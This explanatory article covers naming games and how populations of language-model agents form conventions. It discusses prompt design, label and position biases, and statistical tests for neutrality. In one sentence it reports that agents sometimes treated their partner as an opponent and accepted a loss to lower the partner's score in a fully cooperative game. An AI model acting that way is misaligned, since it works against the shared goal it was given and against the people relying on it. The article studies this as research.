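# Naming games with arbitrary symbols: testing how language models form conventions

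## What a naming game is and why its labels are meaningless

A naming game models how a group comes to share a word for something when nobody is in charge of choosing it. The members, usually called agents, meet in pairs. In each meeting, the two agents try to produce the same label for an object, and each keeps a record of how its meetings went. No agent sees the whole group or earns anything from group-wide agreement, yet after enough meetings the group often settles on a single label.

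Computer scientists first played the game with simulated agents in the 1990s. Physicists later simplified the rules enough to analyse them mathematically, and social scientists ran the game with paid volunteers. More recently, researchers have run it with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from human text, so they start the game with habits, and a group of them may agree because of those habits rather than because of their interactions. Experimenters therefore use meaningless labels, such as single letters. The main difficulty in interpreting the results is judging how far this precaution separates the effects of interaction from the effects of training.

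### Conventions and their alternatives

Most later work on conventions starts from the account the philosopher David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, drivers on a winding two-lane road care little whether they keep left or right as long as they all do the same, so each chooses a side by working out what the others will do. Lewis called such situations coordination problems. In his first rough definition, a convention is a regularity in how people behave in a recurring coordination problem: everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do.

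Lewis's fuller definition also requires that people would have been content to follow some other regularity if the others had followed it. This alternative makes a convention arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that everyone eats and breathes, but that these regularities are not conventions.

Lewis allowed some alternatives to be better than others. The telephone system in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on the rule that the original caller would call back. This was slightly more convenient than the opposite rule because the caller might still remember the number. Lewis still counted it as a convention because people would have followed the opposite rule if it had caught on.

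Naming-game researchers define a convention as a behaviour shared across a group where another would have served equally well. This definition is stricter because all the labels earn the same reward, so the rewards cannot explain which label wins. But it leaves out what people expect of each other. An experimenter can count an agent's choices, but cannot easily tell what the agent expects, or whether it expects anything.

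Some philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor ties it to how likely each outcome was to emerge. On that view, a label that wins in half of all groups is more arbitrary than one that wins in 95 out of 100, even if both would have worked.

### From Steels's agents to the minimal naming game

In Steels's *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995), five simulated agents on a grid start with no words and have to develop names for one another and for spatial relations such as "left" and "behind". In each conversation, one agent refers to something and another tries to identify it. An agent that lacks a word occasionally makes one up. Each agent also tracks how often a word has worked over its last few uses, and is less likely to change a word that has worked well. This creates a feedback loop, since a word that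 more agents use succeeds more often, which makes agents even less likely to change it.

After 200 conversations, the five agents still had four competing words for some members of their group. After 500, they all used the same name for one member, and after about 1,000 the vocabulary was nearly complete. Luc Steels, the computer scientist who built the system, called these exchanges "language games", a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (Marchetti, Heinsalu and Patriarca, 2020) describes how Steels later had robots with digital cameras invent names for the objects they saw.

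Steels's agents did a good deal of bookkeeping. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), removed almost all of it, and their version is now known as the minimal naming game. There is one object to name. Each agent has a list of words for it, empty at the start. At every step chance picks two agents from the whole population, one as speaker and one as hearer. (A population in which any agent may meet any other is well mixed.) The rules are these:

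- The speaker says a word drawn at random from its list. If the list is empty, the speaker invents a new word and keeps it.
- If the hearer already has that word, the game is a success, and both agents delete every other word from their lists.
- If the hearer does not have the word, the game is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

Here is a possible run with four agents and two invented words, "bem" and "tof". The right-hand columns show each agent's list after the game.

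| Game | Speaker → hearer | Word | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | bem (new) | failure | bem | bem | – | – |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | tof (new) | failure | bem | bem | tof | tof |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | bem | failure | bem | bem | tof, bem | tof |
| 4 | 4 → 1 | tof | failure | bem, tof | bem | tof, bem | tof |
| 5 | 3 → 1 | bem | success | bem | bem | bem | tof |
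| 6 | 1 → 4 | bem | failure | bem | bem | bem | tof, bem |
| 7 | 2 → 4 | bem | success | bem | bem | bem | bem |

After game 4, each word is on three lists. In game 5, agent 3 has both words and picks "bem" at random, which removes "tof" from two lists. If it had said "tof", three agents would have had only "tof", and only agent 2 would have had "bem". After game 5, the group could still have settled on "tof" if agent 4 had spoken often enough, but "bem" had become more likely.

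The rules treat all words alike, so swapping "bem" and "tof" everywhere would leave the rules unchanged. Yet every run ends with one word taking over. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. In a large population that starts half with one word and half with another, chance gives one word a small lead, and the deletions after each success enlarge it. Over many runs, each word should win equally often.

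Baronchelli and colleagues also gave a short argument that the group must eventually reach consensus. Suppose one agent speaks twice to each of the others and says the same word every time. A hearer that lacks the word learns it in the first game, so the second succeeds. After 2(N − 1) such games, where N is the number of agents, every agent has that word and no other. This sequence is very unlikely, but it has some probability p from any starting point. The chance that the group is still divided after k stretches of that length is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

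### How long consensus takes

That argument cannot be used to estimate the waiting time. In simulations, the number of games needed grows roughly as N^(3/2). *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) explains the exponent with an estimate a few lines long.

At first almost every game fails, because different pairs have invented different words, about N/2 of them on average. The agents' word lists grow until successes start to clear them. Suppose each agent holds k words when the total reaches its peak. The hearer then knows the speaker's word with probability of about k/(N/2), or 2k/N. A failure adds one word to the total, while a success removes about 2k. Since most games still fail at this point, gains and losses balance when (2k/N) × 2k is about 1, which makes k proportional to √N. The chance of success at the peak is therefore on the order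 of 1/√N.

Early successes occur mostly between agents that have already met, so the chance of success after t games grows in proportion to t/N², the share of all possible pairs that have met. The peak arrives when this chance reaches 1/√N, which happens when t is of the order of N^(3/2). Clearing out the losing words takes about as long again, because every agent needs at least one success and successes are still rare. This last step is less rigorous than the rest, but it fits the simulations.

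Four times as many agents therefore need about eight times as many games. Measured in population rounds of N pairwise games each, the time only doubles, because it grows as √N. When every agent starts with one of two words, no agent has to invent a word, and the agents reach consensus sooner, after a number of games proportional to N log N. Experiments that offer agents only two labels are closer to this faster case.

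Agents also reach consensus abruptly. The success rate stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply, and the climb takes up a smaller share of the whole process as the population grows. Because the simplest rules produce this sudden jump, it is not by itself evidence that the agents are doing anything clever.

### The game with human players

*The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) tested these predictions on people recruited over the web. In each round, two players saw the same picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. Both answered at the same time, so there was no speaker or hearer. A match earned each player $0.50 and a mismatch cost each $0.25. Players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. They did not know how many people were in the game, and they earned nothing for agreement across the group.

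The experimenters varied who could meet whom. In one arrangement, the players formed a ring-like lattice, each with four fixed neighbours. In another, each player had four partners assigned at random. In the third, the population was well mixed, so any player could meet any other. The main groups had 24 or 48 players, with one well-mixed group of 96.

| Who could meet | Group sizes | Average share using the most popular name |
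|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours on a lattice | 24, 48 | 30% |
| Four randomly assigned partners | 24, 48 | 33% |
| Anyone | 24, 48, 96 | 96% |

In the well-mixed groups of 24, one name had passed 60% by round 12, and the groups reached full agreement on it between rounds 20 and 22. (Each player plays once per round here, so a round contains N/2 interactions, half as many as a population round.) On the lattice and in the random networks, players formed clusters that agreed internally but not with neighbouring clusters. The games lasted only 25 to 40 rounds, so these groups might have reached consensus later, as they eventually would in the minimal naming game.

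The players also behaved much like the simple agents. In 95% of cases, the name a player typed would have been on that player's list under the minimal rules. This test is fairly loose, since a list can hold several names and any of them counts. But when the researchers simulated agents that followed the rules 95% of the time and chose at random otherwise, the group results looked the same as before.

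Centola and Baronchelli considered whether a name might have won because it was already popular. In the games with free typing, players came up with more different names than there were people in the group, which is evidence against a single obvious favourite. The researchers also ran two games with a fixed list of ten names, shuffled for each player, and got similar results. Those ten were the most popular names for baby girls in the United States in 2012, including Sophia, Emma and Olivia, so they already had associations for players. Shuffling removes the advantage of being first on the list, but not any advantage from those associations. Two games are also far too few to show whether some names win more often than others. The experiment provides good evidence that people can form a convention through local interaction, but much less evidence about why a particular name won.

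### What changes when the players are language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then samples one, meaning that it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives one label a probability of 60% and another 40%. At temperature 1 it picks the first label 60% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 it does so 69% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the figure approaches 100%, so a low temperature can turn a mild preference into a unanimous one.

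Unlike a person, a model in these experiments remembers earlier rounds only through its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Playing the game does not change its weights, the internal numbers set during training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), for example, a program writes each agent's recent rounds into that agent's next prompt. This record is empty at the start.

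The agents in such a population are typically copies of one model, with the same weights and therefore the same preferences. They differ only in their prompts and in random sampling, so their shared preferences add up across the group. Centola and Baronchelli's volunteers had each known different people with names like Emma and Olivia, so any preferences they had among names would partly cancel out.

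If 24 copies of a model each choose a letter of the alphabet and pick "A" 95% of the time, about 23 of them will say "A" before any has seen another's answer. Two copies chosen at random will both say "A" about 90% of the time. If the copies had no preference among the 26 letters, a pair would match about 4% of the time. The copies have not influenced each other, and each would have said "A" whatever the others said, so their agreement is not a convention in Lewis's sense, although it would look like one to an observer who saw only the answers.

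Something close to this example happened when Ashery and colleagues let their agents choose from the full alphabet. Agents with an empty memory overwhelmingly picked "A", and the population went on to settle on "A", even though a letter has no meaning as a name for anything. Using meaningless labels removes one source of preference, but experimenters still have to measure the preference that remains.

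### Label preferences and knowledge of the game

Training can give a model knowledge of how such games go, as well as a favourite letter. Its training text may include explanations of coordination problems, advice on how to solve them, or published naming-game studies. The model could learn from these that it helps to repeat a name that has just worked, or to try the partner's name after a mismatch. It could also learn that groups in these experiments usually end in agreement.

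Swapping two labels throughout a prompt, including the record of past rounds, shows whether a model favours a particular label or repeats whichever one last succeeded. A model that favours "A" will still pick "A" after the swap. If it instead repeats the last successful label, its answer will change because the swap has changed the label recorded for that round. Repeating the last successful label works equally well with "A", "Q" or a string of random characters.

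Meaningless labels therefore help only with label preferences, not with knowledge of the game. A label preference makes it unclear why one label won, whereas knowledge of the game makes it unclear why the group agreed at all. Even when the labels are perfectly balanced and the winner depends on who met whom, the group may have reached agreement only by using a strategy that every copy had learned beforehand.

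## Turning the game into prompts for language models

In a naming game with language models, an ordinary program runs the population and calls the model only when an agent has to choose a label. The model can draw only on its training and the prompt, so the wording of the prompt matters as much as the rules. Ashery and colleagues had to make several choices about that wording, most of which have drawbacks as well as benefits.

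### One game, step by step

At each step, the program draws two agents at random and sends the model a separate prompt for each. Each prompt contains the rules, a list of letters to choose from and that agent's record of recent games. The model answers each prompt without seeing the other answer. The program then compares the two letters and adds the result to both agents' records.

| Setting | Value |
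|---|---|
| Agents (N) | 24 |
| Name pool (W) | 10 letters |
| Memory (H) | last 5 games |
| Match | +100 points for each agent |
| Mismatch | −50 points for each agent |
| Temperature | 0.5 |
| Longest answer | 6 tokens |

Ashery and colleagues describe the sizes as a compromise. They wanted enough letters to give agents a real choice and enough memory for agents to learn from, while keeping runs short enough to repeat many times.

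Random pairing favours consensus, since Centola and Baronchelli's volunteers reached it quickly only when anyone could be paired with anyone. But it doesn't show what happens when agents keep meeting the same few neighbours, which *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) tests with 16 agents on fixed networks.

The agents choose simultaneously, as in the human experiment. This gives them the same role, but it makes the minimal naming game a less exact benchmark. In that game, only the speaker chooses a word, and a success deletes every other word from both lists. In the language model version, a success adds one line to each agent's record, and a competing letter disappears only when the last game that included it drops out of memory. After five matches in a row on one letter, an agent's record contains no other letter. The program determines what an agent forgets, and critics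 have objected to this kind of hard-coded pruning. The *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025) defends the update rule as an integral part of the standard experiment.

A short memory also keeps the number of possible records manageable. With two labels, each remembered game can take four forms, so there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible full records at H = 5 and 64 at H = 3. With ten labels and H = 5, there are ten billion, too many to examine one by one.

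The payoffs keep the two-to-one ratio of the human game. If an agent thinks its partner will say a given letter with probability p, choosing that letter earns an average of 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points, so the best choice is the letter the partner is most likely to say. This is true for any payoffs that make a match better than a mismatch, so the exact numbers should not matter to an agent that works out its best move.

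The prompt's wording could still matter, because language models respond to wording as well as to incentives. The prompt puts the words "SAME", "REWARDED", "DIFFERENT" and "PUNISHED" in capitals, which makes it clear that the aim is to match. The experiment therefore tests whether an incentive to match one partner leads to agreement across a group, and cannot show whether models would discover for themselves that agreement is useful.

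### A population described as one partner

Ashery and colleagues' prompt describes a partnership game in which Player 1 and Player 2 play 100 rounds together. It does not mention a population. Suppose an agent has met three others, which chose "Q", "M" and "X". Its next prompt lists these games as rounds 1, 2 and 3, with Player 2 choosing "Q", then "M", then "X", so the three agents appear as a single partner who keeps changing letters.

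In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) reuse the prompt and explain that it doesn't mention the group because they want each decision to depend only on the agent's own history. A model that isn't told about the group cannot optimize for group-wide agreement, and its prompt contains fewer cues that might trigger recall of published experiments on populations.

But a good strategy for the game in the prompt can differ from a good one for the game the agents are really playing. If two fixed partners both follow the rule "after a mismatch, switch to your partner's letter", one moves from "Q" to "M" while the other moves from "M" to "Q", and they mismatch again in every later round. In a large population the same rule does much less harm, because each agent usually meets someone else next. A model that reasoned carefully about the two-player game might avoid the rule, even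 though it helps the population to agree.

The omission also takes the experiment further from Lewis's definition of a convention, in which people expect the other members of their group to conform. These agents can form expectations only about Player 2. The results therefore apply to agents that do not know they belong to a group, and agents that do know might behave differently.

### An answer before the reasons

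The prompt asks the model, as an outsider to the game, which action Player 1 should choose, and the program uses the answer as the agent's move. Ashery and colleagues call this forecasting by an outside observer, although the wording asks for advice rather than a prediction. Flint and colleagues say this framing is less likely to set off a model's safety training than a direct instruction to take part.

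The drawback of asking a model for advice is that it may recommend a move it would not make as a player. A person asked for advice on a coordination game might also fall back on textbook strategies. If models do the same, this framing brings in prior knowledge that meaningless labels cannot remove.

The model must give its chosen letter first and its reason second. Many prompts use the opposite order because written reasoning often improves a model's answers. Ashery and colleagues decided against that order because each token a model produces depends on the tokens before it. Reasoning written before the choice could bring in the model's own biases and influence the choice, which would make the source of any preference harder to find.

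The prompt also includes an instruction to think step by step before deciding, but the six-token limit leaves room for the letter and almost none for reasoning. The experiment effectively records the model's immediate response to a short list of past games. This makes the response easier to study, but many current models write out long reasoning before they answer and may play differently.

### Checking that the models follow the prompt

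Any letter on the list is a valid answer, so a model could give one without understanding the rules. Ashery and colleagues therefore tested comprehension separately. They took the records of eight agents from one run (five for one of the models), recreated the prompt for each game those agents had played, and asked the model factual questions about it. This gave about 100 test games per model.

The questions were of three kinds:

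- **Rules:** the highest and lowest possible payoff, the permitted actions, and the payoff for a given pair of choices.
- **Time:** the current round, and what a player chose or earned in a particular round.
- **Totals:** how often a player had chosen a given letter, and that player's total score.

Accuracy was nearly always above 80% and mostly close to 100%. The one exception was Llama-2, the oldest model, which did poorly at counting how often it had played a letter. It often counted for the wrong player or added both players together. Flint and colleagues later asked other models similar questions, using 100 agents with random memories instead of records from a single run. Counting was again the most common weakness.

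An agent that cannot count reliably will struggle to follow a rule such as "choose the letter that has come up most often". It could still follow "repeat the letter that worked last time", which only requires finding one line in the record. The prompt includes the score for each round and the running total so that models do not have to do the arithmetic.

High accuracy shows that a model can find facts in the prompt, but not that it uses them sensibly. Ashery and colleagues also report that agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to lower the partner's score, which makes no sense in a game where both players always receive the same payoff. None of the comprehension questions asks which letter is the best choice, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still mistake the game for a competitive one.

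### Agreement in four models

Ashery and colleagues ran the game with Meta's Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each model, they averaged 40 runs to track how often pairs matched over time.

Populations of all four models reached consensus. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly became dominant. All the models except Llama-2 had a shared convention by population round 15, after 360 games, or about 30 per agent, since each game involves two agents. Centola and Baronchelli's groups of 24 people agreed after 20 to 22 games each, although they could type any name. Llama-2 was slower, but its age may not fully explain this, because it was also the only model that the researchers ran in a compressed version.

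The minimal naming game, restricted to ten words, produced a similar curve, although this does not show that the models follow its rules.

Ashery and colleagues also tried larger populations and other name pools, but only with Llama-3-70B. Populations of 200 agents reached consensus in a comparable number of population rounds. This is not very surprising, because the number of rounds in the minimal game with ready-made words grows as log N, so 200 agents should need only about 1.7 times as many rounds as 24.

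Populations also reached consensus when they could choose from all 26 letters, but the agents favoured "A" from the start, so this result is weak evidence about whether more options make coordination harder. Because the ten-letter pool leaves out "A", it is the better test of whether interaction produces agreement.

### Newer models and different prompts

These four models date from 2023 and 2024. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the experiment on models from 2026, but it changes the protocol. One agent speaks, the other listens, and only the listener's memory changes. The agents choose among three meaningless five-letter strings and remember the last 20 labels they have heard. The prompt states that both players are choosing a label for the same thing in repeated interactions, but it includes no payoffs and no goal of agreement.

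Populations of 24 agents still agreed on a label. When all the agents were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, and started with empty memories, they settled on different labels in different runs.

One set of runs tested the newest models in mixed populations, where half the agents were copies of a larger model and half were copies of a smaller one. Each agent began with a memory full of its own model's label. All 48 runs with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ended in agreement, 39 of them on Opus's starting label. The larger model's label also won most often in the pairs from the GPT-5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families. These results show that newer models can resolve a disagreement, which is a different task from settling on a label when none has a head start.

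Minegishi and colleagues attribute the larger models' advantage to a stronger preference for the most common label in an agent's memory. If one of two labels fills 60% of the memory, an agent that copied a random entry would say that label 60% of the time. They estimate that the smallest Gemma 4 model would say it 72% of the time and the largest 77%. Agents with a stronger preference for their majority label are harder to switch to another one.

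This also suggests how a population can agree without any incentive. Agents that tend to repeat whatever is most common in their prompts will tend to spread a label that gets ahead, whether or not any of them is trying to coordinate. Minegishi and colleagues argue that their game excludes knowledge from training because the labels have no meaning. But a model's tendency to repeat patterns in its prompt also comes from training, and using random strings as labels does not remove it.

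*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) leaves much less for the model to decide. The program picks the speaker's word at random from its list, as in the minimal game. The model sees only the listener's list and the new word, and answers yes or no when asked whether to add it. If the answer is yes, the program treats the round as a success and both agents delete all their other words. If the answer is no, the program treats it as a failure and the listener adds the word. A model that took the question literally would reverse the standard rules, because it would answer yes to an unfamiliar word and so delete the rest of the listener's list. The design keeps the mathematical rules intact, but its results depend heavily on how the model interprets the question.

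### How wording changes the result

Ashery and colleagues tested two other versions of their prompt, one written as a narrative and one as bullet points. Populations still reached consensus, but the researchers tried these versions only with Llama-3-70B and two labels at a time.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested prompt wording on more models. It introduces SILICA, a set of five well-known social experiments adapted for language models, including a naming game. Bin Tareaf ran it on twelve models with downloadable weights, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The naming game again has 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five games. A population counts as having formed a convention when at least 95% of its last 50 games were matches, and a run stops after 3,000 games, or 125 population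 rounds.

In the standard version, most models had 30 runs each. Ten of the twelve formed conventions:

| Models | Share of runs with a convention |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), Gemma-2-9B, R1-Distill-7B | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B | 90% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0% |

All agents saw the names in the same order, which may have made agreement easier. Bin Tareaf later tested this by shuffling the lists.

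Llama-3.1-8B never formed a convention in this study, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B did under Ashery and colleagues' prompt. The two studies differ in model size, temperature and wording, so we cannot tell which of these caused the different results.

Bin Tareaf then changed one feature of the set-up at a time and ran each variant ten times. Some changes affected only the format, such as presenting the agent's persona (a short description of who it is supposed to be) as a table instead of a sentence. Others affected the content, such as making the persona self-interested.

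Changing the sentence to a table stopped Phi-3 from forming conventions. It formed them in 27 of 30 runs (90%) with the sentence, but in none of ten with the table. The table contained the same information as the sentence, and none of it was about the game. The drop is far too large to be due to chance.

The self-interested persona had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which went from never forming a convention to always forming one. This may be because a self-interested agent focuses more on points, which it can earn in this game only by matching. Ashery and colleagues' prompt already includes the goal of maximising one's own points, which may partly explain why their populations agreed. Bin Tareaf's result also shows that failure to agree can depend on the prompt as much as success can.

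The six Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models were less sensitive. They formed conventions in every run under these changes of format and content, although Qwen2.5-7B failed in one of three runs when Bin Tareaf shuffled the lists of names. Across the naming game and two games about cooperation, changes in content had a statistically significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes in format in 8 of 71. The format effects are rarer but more worrying for experimenters, because a change that adds no information should make no difference.

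Asking for reasoning before the answer could also have large effects. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other, this instruction cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate by 99 percentage points. Players in a naming game have no such incentive, so the effect may differ in size. The result is still a reason to test naming games with the reasoning both before and after the answer, rather than assume that the order affects only how easy the results are to interpret.

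## Choosing labels and measuring preferences before any interaction

Before researchers can attribute the choice of a label to interaction, they need to know which labels the model already favours. They measure this by giving the model the game's prompt many times with an empty memory and counting how often it chooses each label. A pool of labels is neutral for that model if every label comes up equally often. Exact neutrality is unlikely, so researchers have to decide how small a preference they can accept and then collect enough data to show that the true preference is no larger.

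### Why every agent picks "A"

The whole alphabet doesn't work as a pool of labels because agents overwhelmingly pick "A" before they have interacted with anyone. Ashery and colleagues found this in 480 choices by Llama-3-70B agents with an empty memory. In 20 runs of the game, the populations also settled on "A".

The count doesn't show why the model picks "A". Even when the model's memory is empty, the prompt includes the rule that players score by matching, so the model may pick "A" because it is a sensible guess at what a partner will say. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. People choose them because they stand out, hoping that others will too.

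*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on multiple-choice questions under three instructions: pick an option, guess what someone else would pick, or try to coordinate. Models agreed with one another more than people did when told only to pick, but the gap narrowed under the other two instructions. Because the models agreed even when they had no reason to match, their agreement suggests a shared default more than reasoning about a partner.

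Such defaults can appear even when they lower agents' scores. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 agents chose points on a grid and could learn from their neighbours' results. The agents picked the exact centre in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices. They then spent several rounds spreading out, and they scored lower than agents told to randomise.

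Even a pool without "A" may include weaker favourites, which only a statistical test can reveal.

### Testing ten letters

For the ten-letter pool, Ashery and colleagues used a chi-square test. A model with no preference should choose each letter about a tenth of the time. The test compares the observed count for each letter with this expected count and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

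The p-value is the probability of a total at least this large if the model has no preference. Ashery and colleagues counted a model as biased if its p-value was below 0.05. By this criterion, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 were biased, with p-values of 0.001 or less, but Llama-2 (0.100) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.410) were not counted as biased.

These verdicts depend on the size of the preference and on the number of choices, which ranged from 4,500 to 15,000. If a model picked one letter 11% of the time and the other nine equally often, the test would detect this preference just over 80% of the time with 15,000 choices, but less than 30% of the time with 4,500. The result with a p-value of 0.100 came from 4,500 choices, so that model may have passed partly because the test was weaker. The result with a p-value of 0.410 and one of the two failures both came from 10,000 choices, so sample size does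 not explain why their verdicts differ.

A model can also fail because of a very small preference. With 10,000 choices, picking one letter 11.6% of the time and splitting the rest evenly among the other letters would produce a p-value of 0.001.

The coordination index, used by Aharon and colleagues, measures the size of a preference as the probability that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a score of 1 when players match no more often than chance. In the example where one letter is chosen 11.6% of the time, the score is about 1.003, so two agents with empty memories would match 10.03% of the time instead of 10%. If agents picked "A" from the whole alphabet 95% of the time, the score would be above 23. Both models would count as biased, but only the second model's agents would usually agree before any interaction. The smaller preference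 still matters because such preferences can grow with group size.

### Testing two letters

Ashery and colleagues studied the source of collective bias mainly with a pool of two letters, "Q" and "M". For this pool they used an exact binomial test, which gives the probability that a model with no preference would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The intervals in the last column are calculated from their published counts.

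| Model | Choices | Share choosing "M" | p-value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 5,000 | 48.7% | 0.068 | 47.5–49.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,000 | 50.8% | 0.116 | 50.0–51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10,000 | 50.2% | 0.757 | 49.3–51.0% |
| Llama-2-70b | 10,000 | 50.1% | 0.849 | 49.3–50.9% |

All four p-values are above 0.05, and Ashery and colleagues describe the agents as initially unbiased. The data rule out a strong preference like the one for "A", but not a weak one. With 10,000 choices, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point. A model whose true probability of choosing "M" was 51% would pass this test about half the time with 10,000 choices and about 70% of the time with 5,000.

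Smaller samples make passing easier still. With 100 choices, a model with a 55-to-45 preference would pass about 86% of the time. A researcher looking for a neutral pool could therefore accept a biased one because they collected too little data.

### Why an equivalence test is better

An equivalence test instead starts by assuming that the model's preference is unacceptably large. The researcher first sets limits on the acceptable preference, such as choosing a label between 49% and 51% of the time, and the model passes only if the data rule out anything beyond them. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against each limit. At the 5% level, passing both is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval lying inside the limits. A small sample gives a wide interval, so collecting less data makes passing harder.

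Bin Tareaf used this kind of test to compare models with human results, fixing the limits before the first run. It would work equally well for label preferences. On the published counts for "Q" and "M", Llama-2 and Claude would pass with limits of one percentage point either side of 50%, though Claude only narrowly. Llama-3.1 would need limits of two points, and Llama-3 would need three. The binomial test gives the same result for all four models, so it doesn't show these differences.

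The drawback is that this test needs a lot of data. A perfectly neutral model would need about 21,000 choices to have an 80% chance of passing with limits of one point. Halving the limits would raise that to about 86,000. How strict the limits should be depends on how much a population of the planned size would amplify a small preference.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Researchers can avoid sampling error if they can access a model's next-token probabilities. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) give the model a prompt that stops where the label should appear, then rescale the probabilities of the allowed labels to add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are the agent's policy for the memory included in the prompt. The policy for an empty memory shows the agent's individual bias.

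To check this method, they had Microsoft's Phi-4 play with the words "his" and "her" and sampled 1,000 answers for each of the 64 possible full records at H = 3. The sampled and calculated policies differed at the 5% significance level in four cases, about as many as chance would produce. This is good evidence that the method works for simulating populations. But 1,000 samples leave a margin of error of up to three percentage points, so the check could easily miss a one-point discrepancy, which would matter in a test of neutrality.

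Because a lower temperature strengthens any preference, researchers also need to measure preferences at the temperature they will use in the game.

### Random strings and the 0.005 threshold

Letters appear in many settings that could lead a model to prefer some over others. To avoid this, Ashery and colleagues also used strings of six random characters, such as "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6". Digits and upper-case and lower-case letters allow about 57 billion such strings, so a model is unlikely to have learned anything about a particular one or to have read about a naming game that used it.

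A model may still prefer some random strings to others, because it can assign quite different probabilities to strings that all look like nonsense to a person. Ashery and colleagues therefore accepted a pool only if the model's choices with an empty memory had a Jensen–Shannon distance of less than 0.005 from an even split.

This distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Call the model's split P, the even split U, and the average of the two M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

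½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(U‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ p ln(p/m).

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence. If the model chooses one of two labels with probability 0.5 + d, and d is small, the divergence is about d²/2 and the distance about d/√2. A distance of 0.005 therefore gives a d of about 0.007, or a split of 50.7 to 49.3. If 0.005 were the limit for the divergence instead, d could reach 0.1, and a split of 60 to 40 would be acceptable. (With base-2 logarithms, the two limits are about 50.6% and 58%.)

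The names are easy to confuse, but one of Ashery and colleagues' results suggests that they did mean the distance. They tested a base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It chose "Q" over "M" 52.5% of the time, which they called biased, so they looked for a pair of random strings instead. That split is well over the limit for the distance, but would have been far below a limit of 0.005 for the divergence. The base model chose between the strings they accepted with probabilities of 49.4% and 50.6%, which is within the limit for the distance.

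The threshold works much like the limits in an equivalence test. Ashery and colleagues also read the base model's probabilities directly, which avoided sampling error. The results for that model's random strings are therefore better evidence of initial neutrality than the tests on "Q" and "M".

A measured preference applies only to the model and prompt tested. With the same letters, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 chose "Q" about 49% of the time, against 52.5% for the base model. In the published version of *Group size effects*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) note that initial training, later training and the wording of the prompt may all contribute to individual bias, and their set-up cannot easily separate these causes. They add that a model's preference in this game may differ from its preference in another task. A new prompt therefore needs a new test. Testing with an empty memory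 also cannot detect preferences that appear only after some history.

### Preferences for a position in the list

A model may also favour whichever label comes first in the prompt. Aharon and colleagues found that models often rely on the order of the options, and more reasoning did not necessarily help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long explanation and then chose the first item in a shuffled list.

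If every agent sees the labels in the same order, a preference for the first position has the same effect as a preference for the first label. Suppose agents choose between two labels and pick the one listed first 80% of the time. With a fixed order, two agents with empty memories match 68% of the time, usually on the first label. If each agent sees a random order instead, the preference for the first position remains but no longer favours either label, and the agents match only 50% of the time.

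Shuffling can also hide a preference for position. A model that always chose the first of ten letters would pass the chi-square test if the lists were shuffled, because each letter would come first about a tenth of the time. Researchers should therefore count choices by position as well as by label. They also need enough different orders. Aharon and colleagues used three random orders for each question, which reduces the problem but cannot put every option first when a question has more than three options. Ten rotations of a ten-letter list would put each letter in each position once.

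Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every interaction, so list order cannot explain why their populations favoured particular letters. It may still have affected how quickly they agreed.

### What happened when SILICA shuffled its lists

In the standard version of Bin Tareaf's SILICA, every agent saw the names in the same order. Six models formed a convention by game 50, the earliest the program could detect one. Bin Tareaf kept detailed records for five of these models, and in all five, each of the first twenty games was a match on the first name in the list.

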